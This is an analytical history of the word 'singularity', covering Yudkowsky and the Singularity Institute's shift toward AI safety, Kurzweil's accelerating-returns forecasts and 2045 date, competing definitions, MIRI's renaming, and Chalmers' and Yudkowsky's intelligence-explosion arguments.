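For most of its first decade, the institute warned that superintelligence might kill everyone while hoping to build it. Yudkowsky defended this in 2001 by arguing that somebody would build a superintelligence anyway, so it had better be somebody who understood the danger. His argument is consistent, but whether it justifies taking part depends on how much safer the careful project would be. The table is based on the assumptions that a careless rival's machine has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that only the first machine matters.

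| What the careful project does | Chance of finishing first | Risk from its own machine | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0% | None | 90% |
| Hurries | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Takes more care | 25% | 20% | 72.5% |
| Takes much more care | 25% | 5% | 69% |
| Hurries without knowing how to make it safe | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The first four rows resemble a real dilemma closely enough to explain why people disagreed. By late 2002, Yudkowsky thought that he and everyone else were in the last row, where winning the race achieves nothing. He observed that researchers could easily imagine a competitor beating them but found it hard to imagine that they themselves might kill six billion people.

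Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, was not persuaded. In the comments on Yudkowsky's original post, he argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important, and would also finish too late to matter. Yudkowsky replied that doing the right thing "is the AI", so safety was not a separate module to complete first. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in arriving sooner unless the plan led somewhere good. Nesov was right, but Legg had identified a weakness, since a perfect theory is no use if somebody else has already built the machine. Carl Shulman thought it could make sense to give up some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that people tend to use this argument in a biased way.

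The charge of presumption is harder to answer. In a parable from November 2008, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted in the book of their debate, Hanson imagined a company seeking investment in a set of tools that improve one another, which it plans to keep secret until it can suddenly "take over the world". He asked what evidence would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Hanson questioned whether a small team could get so far ahead of everyone else, and the institute had no comparable achievement to point to.

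A team that succeeded would be making a decision for everyone. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered the question of who he was to decide what "Friendliness" meant with "Absolutely nobody!" and said that a mature AI would give its programmers' morality no special weight. In 2004 he proposed that it should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI would recognise that Fred really wants box B. Under this proposal, programmers could not simply impose their own wishes, but they would still choose the method for working out everyone else's, and most people would have no say in whether to switch the machine on.

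Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He thought its argument for its own work was "both wrong and poorly argued". He objected, among other things, that an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because its designers might have made a mistake. The institute agreed that such mistakes were dangerous, so his objection is a good reason to delay building such an AI, but a weaker reason to stop studying how to build it safely.

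### Calling for a halt

Yudkowsky eventually gave up the race to build superintelligence. In 2023 he publicly called for a halt to the development of advanced AI, and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As of 2025 and 2026, he does not object to superintelligence in principle, but he thinks nobody should build one with anything like present methods, because nobody knows how to control its goals.

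This is close to the relinquishment he had dismissed in 2001. He wrote then that countries were not united enough to enforce it and that cheaper computers would eventually let a lone hacker build an AI in a basement. In a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still doubted that any law could delay AI for long. The most capable systems now need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which makes a ban easier to enforce.

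Yudkowsky's earlier mistakes are a reason to be careful about his present certainty. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was originally meant to argue that some dramatic and apparently overconfident belief had guided his work at every stage, but its author was not sure this could be defended. Yudkowsky was certainly far too confident about nanotechnology and about the goodness of superintelligence. The second mistake led him to underestimate the danger, so his record is not simply one of exaggerating risks.

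A halt might also fail in the long run for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2001, if better methods let people build a superintelligence with far fewer chips. He and Soares suggest using the time a halt gains to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving the problem. Making people more intelligent was also Yudkowsky's plan in 1996, before he decided that AI would be faster.

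## Ray Kurzweil and the splitting of the word "singularity"

While the Singularity Institute was shifting its focus from building superintelligence quickly to building it safely, the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a different meaning of "the Singularity". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined it as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Vinge had used the word for the creation of a greater-than-human mind. Kurzweil also expected such minds, but he saw them as one stage in an acceleration that began with the origin of life, and he thought people would merge with them.

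### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law holds that evolution and technology both progress exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, for example. Success also attracts money, so the growth rate itself can rise, which he called "double" exponential growth. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but he expected a new one to take over each time. On the website Edge, he described Moore's law as only the fifth method to keep computing on its exponential path, after earlier ones that included relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

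Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of innovation doubles every ten years, and that the twentieth century achieved as much as twenty years would at the rate of 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that would take seven. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years' worth, a thousand times as much as the twentieth. The factor of a thousand comes from ten doublings, or 2^10. The 20,000 is a little high, since exact doubling every decade gives about 15,000.

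As the table shows, Kurzweil's law doesn't imply that the time keeps halving, though the drop from fourteen years to seven makes it easy to think so. If the time did keep halving, the total would never exceed 28 years, and infinite progress would fit in before 2028. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues the series in roughly this way to show that it ends in absurdity.

| Twenty years' worth of progress | Time taken if it halves each time | Time taken if the rate doubles every decade |
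|---|---|---|
| First | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Second | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fifth | 10.5 months | 2.8 years |
| Tenth | 10 days | 1.4 years |

Exponential curves, including the one behind the last column, have no mathematical singularity, and neither does double exponential growth. Kurzweil agreed that the growth rates "will still be finite" and wrote only that they would look vertical to people with unenhanced brains. The lack of a mathematical singularity is the computer scientist Toby Walsh's first quibble with the name in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

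Kurzweil also wrote that progress was approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because where it seems to bend depends on how much of it is graphed. The bend seems to come at about the seventh doubling on a graph of ten, and at about the seventeenth on a graph of twenty, where the first ten look flat. No date on such a curve is special, so Kurzweil needed some other reason to pick one.

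Kurzweil's long-run evidence is a chart of major events, which he supported with fifteen lists compiled by other people. The gaps between events shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Each of these two gaps is about half the time from its first event to 2005, when Kurzweil published his book. If the series kept to this pattern, infinitely many events would occur before 2005, so the chart does not show the exponential growth that his law describes. The pattern probably arises just because people remember recent events in more detail, and all fifteen compilers were looking back from roughly the same date.

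Kurzweil was on firmer ground when he complained that forecasters assume the present rate of change will continue. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted drugs within fifty years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten. American regulators approved the first of the new, highly effective weight-loss drugs in 2021, after eighteen years, which is closer to his forecast than to Watson's. (They work largely by making people want to eat less, which neither man had predicted.)

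### Why 2045

Kurzweil got his date by comparing computers with brains, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains. He estimated that a computer needs 10^16 calculations a second to do what a human brain does, so matching ten billion brains would take 10^26. He assumed that by 2030 the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion machines at $1,000 each.

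| Date | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Computing power built that year | Compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 10^17 | 10^26 | About equal |
| 2045 | 10^26 | 10^35 | A billion times as much |

Going from the first row to the second takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. In 2005 Kurzweil thought computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year. At that pace, thirty doublings would take until the early 2060s. He thought special chips and idle computers might raise the first figure to 10^20, but even then annual doubling would not reach 10^26 until the early 2050s. His date therefore depends on the growth rate continuing to rise.

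The rate of improvement has fallen instead. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, whereas doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. Kurzweil now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, which would stretch the thirty doublings to forty years, but he keeps the date of 2045.

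The choice of a billion is also hard to justify. AI Impacts asks why a profound disruption would not come in the early 2030s too, when each year's new computers would already match all of humanity. It suggests that the billion makes more sense as an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

Kurzweil knew that hardware was not enough, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. On his book's website, he predicted effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means conversing in writing so well that judges can't tell it from a person. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the speed of this progress with that of hardware, so he had not shown that the software would be ready in time. The whole-brain models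 did not arrive, but neural networks that learned largely from text have made 2029 look like a reasonable date for passing the test.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil thought people would keep up with the machines by merging with them. Robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain and connect its neurons to computers. The machine part of each mind would double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so most of a person's thinking would soon happen in the machine part. He concluded that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". On this view, the Singularity is an extreme case of intelligence amplification.

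Calling the machines human doesn't ensure that they will behave well. Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to seem like "devoted servants" to anyone who chose not to merge with them, because he thought they would respect their biological heritage and could provide this service with a trivial part of their power. Yudkowsky had by then given up a similar confidence in superior minds. People who did merge would face a similar problem, because the biological part of each mind would depend on the goodwill of a machine part that soon dwarfed it.

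Other enthusiasts thought this picture was too tame. The AI researcher Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, complained that Kurzweil sometimes described the world after the Singularity as much like the present one, "but with funkier technology around". Goertzel borrowed the word "Transcension" for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether it comes quickly or slowly, whereas Kurzweil's definition ties that change to acceleration.

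Kurzweil also broadened the word "Singularitarian". Yudkowsky had asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word and defined it to require activism. Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, even without acting on it. Yudkowsky later suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

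In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the Singularity mainly as the merger itself. He expects people to start connecting the upper layers of the brain to computers over the Internet in the 2030s, and to have multiplied their intelligence millions of times by 2045. He calls "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a change with their present intelligence. This is closer to Vinge's view, except that Kurzweil expects people to become intelligent enough to adapt as the change happens. He also warns that humanity may not survive if people fail to manage the dangers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, still explains the name by a function that shoots towards infinity, an explanation Kurzweil had been rejecting for twenty years.

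### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky was tired of seeing different ideas "mashed up into Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he distinguished three of them and described a modest core claim and a bolder claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Bolder claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
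| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a greater mind will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds are better at increasing intelligence, which creates a feedback loop | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

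The three core claims support one another, but the bolder claims conflict. If change follows a predictable curve, the future is not absolutely unpredictable. Kurzweil's followers could avoid the contradiction by claiming to predict only how much computing power will exist, and not what greater minds will do with it. But Kurzweil predicted much more, including longer lives, an end to pollution and intelligence spreading through the universe.

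A smooth curve is harder to reconcile with an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil thought machines would keep the existing trend going by taking over the research just as it became too fast for people. Yudkowsky thought they would break the trend, because they could think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second in 2045 and about 10^42 in 2080. That is 53 doublings in 35 years, or one every eight months. On these figures, machines a billion times as powerful as all of humanity would improve computers only a little faster than human engineers did in 2005.

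Kurzweil also described an intelligence explosion when he wrote that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's would make a century of progress in an hour. But on his own curve, innovation in 2100 is only about a thousand times as fast as in 2000, so an hour would bring about six weeks of progress at the 2000 rate.

An intelligence explosion also conflicts with the event horizon. Expecting greater minds to keep improving themselves is a prediction about what they will do, and those minds might prefer to stop. The explosion is also sensitive to small differences in how many further improvements each one leads to. If the average is 0.99, the first improvement produces about a hundred in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.01, the thousandth round alone contains about 21,000, and the numbers keep growing.

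### Nine meanings

The three schools did not cover every meaning of "singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the neuroscientist Sandberg (2010) wrote that the term had "acquired an unfortunately large number of meanings" and listed nine: accelerating change, technology that improves technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a limit to prediction, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the point at which growth starts to slow, and infinite progress in a finite time. He thought few people, if any, believed in the last. Even Vinge's 1993 paper used several of these meanings.

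Some of the nine meanings are almost opposites. If knowledge has an upper limit, it may grow along an S-shaped curve, exponentially at first and then more and more slowly. On this view, the singularity is the moment when progress stops speeding up. Yudkowsky rejected this meaning because it was a definition with no argument for why that moment would matter.

Sandberg's simplest model requires no acceleration. In it, machine intelligence rises from zero by one point a year, and all humans score between 95 and 105. For 95 years the machines look stupid, and over the next ten they overtake everyone. People would experience this as sudden, even though progress was steady.

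Other models show how much depends on small assumptions. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and suppose it grows according to

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people find more. If X starts at 1 and g is 2 per cent a year, then φ = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, which doubles knowledge every 35 years. With φ = 1.1, knowledge becomes infinite after 500 years, and with φ = 1.5 it does so after 100. If φ is less than 1, growth gradually falls behind the exponential.

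Economists had usually chosen equations that ruled out infinite values. Sandberg cites two who rejected as implausible both knowledge that becomes infinite in finite time and knowledge that starts from zero at a definite date, which left only exponential growth. He rightly objected that a formula can fit well for a long time before it fails, as von Foerster's population curve did. The infinity in a formula is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the acceleration that comes before it.

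The survey did not settle what "singularity" meant. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, opened *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) with infinite progress in finite time, the meaning Sandberg thought almost nobody believed in. Walsh took the singularity to be the point when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) combined acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in one definition, which is close to the mixture of meanings Yudkowsky called a paste.

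### The Summits and the university

The Singularity Institute and Kurzweil agreed on little besides the word "singularity", but they did much to spread it. In 2006 they launched the Singularity Summit, which ran every year until 2012. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the groups involved, the institute used the Summit mainly for publicity, hoping that well-known speakers would make its own work look serious. Those speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. The institute's own people sometimes spoke about the intelligence explosion, but often strayed into other subjects, such as rationality. The Summit still drew in some serious thinkers. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, had known of the idea of an intelligence explosion for years, but an invitation to the 2009 Summit led him to write a long paper on it.

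Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in Silicon Valley in 2008. Despite its name, it granted no degrees, but taught people about new technologies and encouraged them to use these to help humanity. *The Singularity Wars* complains that it spent little time on the end of life as people know it, even in Kurzweil's sense, and quotes Yudkowsky's word for its work, "technoyay". One reader replied that helping people contribute to accelerating change, or at least benefit from it, was exactly what a singularity university in Kurzweil's sense should do. Both have a point, because a definition based on acceleration covers almost any new technology.

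Even the people involved were confused. The institute listed Kurzweil as a board member between 2007 and 2010, but according to a comment on the history, the minutes suggest that for most of that time he did not know he was on the board. Graduates of the university began saying they had been "at Singularity last week". The university eventually bought the Summit from the institute.

### "The rapture of the nerds"

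People mocked the idea long before Kurzweil's book. A 1994 magazine piece quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction describes it as an illness whose victims talk excitedly about how pointless it is to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. In 1998 the novelist Ken MacLeod used the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The phrase caught on, usually as "the rapture of the nerds". The science journalist John Horgan wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that the singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one. He later cited Yudkowsky in Scientific American, along with the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes in the resurrection, as examples of intelligent people with preposterous beliefs.

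Kurzweil invited the comparison. He described his discovery of the Singularity as "a progressive awakening", called the last of his six stages of evolution "The Universe Wakes Up", and hoped to live long enough for technology to keep him alive indefinitely. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) promised readers $40 trillion for understanding the essay and said he was serious.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful case for the resemblance in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who expected the end of the world. Both groups feel at odds with the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to living there in new and better bodies. Geraci explained where the hopes came from and what they did for people, which doesn't settle whether the forecasts are correct.

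Yudkowsky replied that the people who called it "geek religion" had typically read "a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity" without learning any of the three theses. That may be true of many critics, but it doesn't answer Geraci, who had studied the subject closely. Other defenders pointed out that Singularitarians have no required beliefs, no sacred text and no punishment for doubters. This shows that they are not a church, but people can hold a belief for religious reasons without belonging to a church.

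Neither the charge nor the replies show whether Kurzweil's forecasts are right. A resemblance to religion is, at most, a reason to check whether hope has influenced the figures. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and is determined not to die, would be 97 in 2045, so he could just live to see the date he forecasts. That proves nothing by itself, but it makes the thirty doublings in thirteen years look more suspicious.

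Some critics did attack the argument. Horgan also objected that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how the brain produces a mind. This was a strong objection to Kurzweil's plan for the software, but it mattered less once researchers found they could train capable AI systems without understanding the brain. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent machines and uploaded minds were possible within a century. But he thought they were less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that the possibility did not excuse neglecting war, poverty, disease and climate change in the meantime.

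## Why writers on AI risk went back to "intelligence explosion"

Good published the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, before Vinge first wrote about his singularity in print in 1983. Between about 2010 and 2014, the writers most worried about superintelligence went back to Good's phrase, although Kurzweil and the Singularity Summit had by then made "singularity" famous.

### The change in print

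The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper on the risks of AI is an early example of the return to "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues began with Good's use of the phrase and said that later authors had called the same idea "the Singularity". They used "intelligence explosion" six times and "Singularity" only once, when they hoped to improve the odds of a "positive Singularity", not counting the opening remark and the names of the institute and its conference. They cited both Vinge and Kurzweil for the later name. This oversimplified the history, because the two men meant different things by it, as Yudkowsky himself had explained in 2007.

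Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, kept the word "singularity" but used it to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described. He placed this "core sense" between a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. The core sense applies whether or not anything becomes infinite.

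Good's phrase soon appeared in titles too. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) called it one of the earliest versions of the modern Singularity concept. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser presented a chapter with "Intelligence Explosion" in its title, which he and his colleague Anna Salamon had written for an academic book with "Singularity" in its title. A preprint was available by the end of March 2012. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that nobody could confidently call AI near or far off, so unlike Kurzweil's book, the chapter did not depend on a date.

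When the institute reprinted Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post "Optimization and the Singularity" in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), it even changed the title to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

Bostrom (2014) gave the fullest explanation in *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the subject to a wide audience. He wrote that people had used "singularity" "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he dropped the word and wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence.

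Bostrom also separated his argument from the growth curves that readers associated with "singularity". Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to about two weeks. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, and Bostrom wrote that the case for taking a revolution in machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

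Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* still uses "singularity" for a radical break in history that superhuman AI would cause, though the author regrets the confusion around the word. But researchers on AI risk now routinely use Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, recommends starting early on new institutions and on AI tools for making better decisions, so that they are ready by the time an explosion is under way.

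### The sale of a name

The institute's official reason for giving up the word was a conflict with Singularity University, which had also used it since 2008. The university was newer but much better connected. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) lists Kurzweil and the director of a NASA research centre among its backers, and Google as a sponsor.

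On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced it had bought the Singularity Summit. The purchase included the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, and the institute agreed to find another name. On 30 January 2013, the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said it wanted to avoid "brand confusion" between the two organisations.

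The sale explains why the institute changed its name that winter, but not why it was willing to sell, or why Chalmers and Bostrom, who had no such agreement, preferred Good's idea. The institute had begun looking for a new name before the sale. In June 2012, a member of its staff posted *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) on the website LessWrong to ask readers for ideas. The staff member wrote that a change within the next year was very unlikely, but the sale brought it forward to just over seven months after the post.

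The post offered four possible names: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. (Other organisations later took names very close to two of these.) One reader thought Good's name sounded the most prestigious. Another expected people to assume that Good had founded the institute, and a third guessed that none of his friends outside the LessWrong community had heard of Good.

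The institute chose a new name that used "machine intelligence" rather than "singularity" or "intelligence explosion". Its market research had found that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that a general name is safer because an organisation's work may change. *The Singularity Wars* points out that "machine intelligence" also avoids "artificial intelligence", a term software companies had shunned since AI fell out of favour in the early 1990s. The new name is therefore good evidence that the institute wanted to drop "singularity", but not that it wanted to replace it with "intelligence explosion".

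### A word that people thought they knew

The post on LessWrong gave a different reason for a change. A possible supporter had sent the institute's "concise summary" to an AI researcher and asked whether the institute was serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", read no further, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not mention. The summary was probably the 2010 paper, which the institute's newsletter calls its "concise summary". If so, using Good's phrase in the opening lines was not enough to prevent confusion with Kurzweil's ideas while the institute still had "Singularity" in its name.

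The post blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book, and claimed that "singularity" had previously meant an intelligence explosion or something close to it. That is only partly right, because Stiegler had already used the word for accelerating change in 1989. But Kurzweil had made one meaning far better known than the rest. For writers on AI risk, this was worse than vagueness, because someone who thinks he knows what a word means, as the AI researcher did, is less likely to ask.

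Chalmers dealt with the ambiguity by defining the word at the start, which helped readers who got as far as the definition. Others were put off by the word itself, which they found embarrassing. The post quoted a friend in Britain who never used it when discussing AI risk, because people he knew thought the Kurzweil version "a bit mental". One commenter knew of a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another warned that explaining the different kinds of singularity could make things worse, since it might sound like "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people obsessed with technology curves.

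Yudkowsky told visitors to his website that the word "singularity" had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that they should "forget the word". He then introduced Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion". The undated page mentions MIRI, so somebody edited it in 2013 or later. But it also describes a book as due in late 2006, so he may have given this advice years before the institute followed it.

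Bostrom had a personal reason to be careful with the word "singularity". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces the ideas in his book to his early years as a transhumanist, in a "fractious quasi-utopian movement" that looked forward to the Singularity. He gave two reasons in the same sentence for avoiding the word, confusion and unwelcome associations, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered to him. A writer who mainly wanted respectability would probably have mentioned confusion too, because it is the more respectable reason. The LessWrong comments are better evidence that embarrassment mattered, because commenters there admitted it.

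Not everyone expected a new name to help. One commenter doubted that reading further would have won the academic over, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity. Another pointed out that the old name attracted clever people who were interested in accelerating change and comfortable with strange ideas.

### A changed purpose

By 2012 the Singularity Institute also had less use for the word "singularity". It said in its newsletter that it had spent twelve years largely on building a movement, and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It set aside most of the money from the sale of the Summit for a "Friendly AI team" and was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The word had helped to fill a conference hall but made it harder to hire academics, so the shift to research helps to explain why the institute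 was willing to sell the name.

The earlier and larger change, from hurrying towards superintelligence to making it safe, probably mattered too, but the evidence is indirect. The institute described its aim as reducing catastrophic risk in the same 2010 paper that put Good's phrase first. But Yudkowsky had been warning about the danger since 2001 and went on using "Singularity" for years, so his vocabulary changed well after his purpose did. The institute never gave this change of purpose as its reason. When it took its new name, it said its mission had not changed. In its newsletter, it even claimed to have argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI threatened human survival, though Yudkowsky was not writing that in 2000. Even if the new purpose did lead to the new wording, the institute was therefore unlikely to say so.

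"Explosion" is also a better word for a warning. Bostrom hoped that people would learn enough "to make the detonation survivable", and he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". Neither image would have worked with "singularity". But the alarm comes more from Bostrom's images than from the phrase "intelligence explosion", which Good had used in a paper urging people to build a superintelligent machine early.

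Kurzweil's success and the embarrassment that came with it probably account for most of the change, because they affected everyone who wrote about the subject, while the sale and the new plans affected only the institute. They are mainly reasons to drop "singularity", however. Good's phrase had its own advantage, because it named a specific mechanism that people could analyse.

### From AI to AI++

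Chalmers used the narrower idea to write out an argument whose steps people could attack one at a time. He defined three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Progress since 2010 makes that forecast look too cautious, but his argument could still hold even if this or any other forecast is wrong.

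Chalmers added that what he called "defeaters" might interrupt the process at any stage. He divided them into disasters, a lack of interest in going on, and deliberate prevention. Vinge had written that the Singularity would happen if it could, whereas Chalmers claimed only that it would happen if nothing stopped it. Someone who accepts his whole argument can therefore still campaign for a ban.

For the first step, Chalmers argued that the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Critics can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck, and Chalmers accepted this possibility.

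The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers required an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. He thought machine learning probably would be extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. Companies use machine learning to build today's leading AI systems, and both kinds of improvement have made them much more capable.

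The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument. Chalmers identified its most important assumption and called it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if the gains keep shrinking, for instance by half each time, and Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. But the thesis does not have to hold for ever. Chalmers suggested a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence, and if every step adds 10 per cent, 49 steps are enough to pass it.

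"A hundred times human intelligence" has no agreed meaning, and some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. His version needs only one ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability, and a second ability that tends to rise with the first. For example, if better programmers can create systems that program better still, programming ability explodes. If scientific ability rises with it, scientific ability explodes too.

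In this version, whether any other ability would also explode is a separate question. Chalmers thought an explosion was more plausible in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy, and he suspected that calculation might follow intelligence more closely than wisdom does. Machines might therefore become vastly better at designing weapons without becoming much better at deciding whether to use them. People who speak of "the Singularity" as one event that transforms everything can easily miss this possibility.

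### Faster or cleverer

Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", a runaway doubling of processing speed, and either can happen without the other. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" described one in 1996.

Chalmers then combined them. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The table shows how long the machines would take to reach a hundred times human intelligence, which requires 49 steps.

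| What improves at each step | Time for 49 steps |
|---|---|
| Intelligence only | 98 years |
| Intelligence and speed | Just under 4 years |
| Intelligence and speed, but speed stops at about a million times the starting rate | About 4 years |

As with Yudkowsky's doublings, a limit on speed makes almost no difference, because the last 29 steps take only half an hour. Without any gain in speed, the same increase in intelligence takes most of a century. In this example, speed makes the change sudden, but the machines become superhuman in Vinge's strong sense only because their intelligence also increases. With speed alone, they would resemble his example of a dog that thinks very fast.

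An objection to one explosion may therefore not apply to the other. Evidence that processors have stopped getting faster would weaken the case for a sudden change, but not the case for superintelligence by the end of a century. Evidence that better designers quickly run out of improvements would weaken the case for superintelligence, but a sudden change could still come from very fast machines that are not much cleverer than people.

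### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. An AI can use the results of its mental work to get better algorithms or more and faster computers, which let it do more mental work and invest again. Yudkowsky asked how much each round yields, which he called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He warned against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general speedup of the economy or technology, which people by then often called a "Singularity".

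He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons, and the reaction depended on k, the average number that one neutron led to. Suppose that each improvement to an AI likewise leads, on average, to k more of the same size. One improvement then leads to a total of

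1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, it has no limit.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | About 152,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 2,047 | 2.5 × 10^30 | No limit |

After ten rounds, an observer might not see much difference between a k of 0.9 and a k of 1.1. After a hundred, the process with a k of 0.9 has stopped, while the one with a k of 1.1 has produced more than a hundred thousand improvements. Modest early self-improvement is therefore weak evidence about what comes later.

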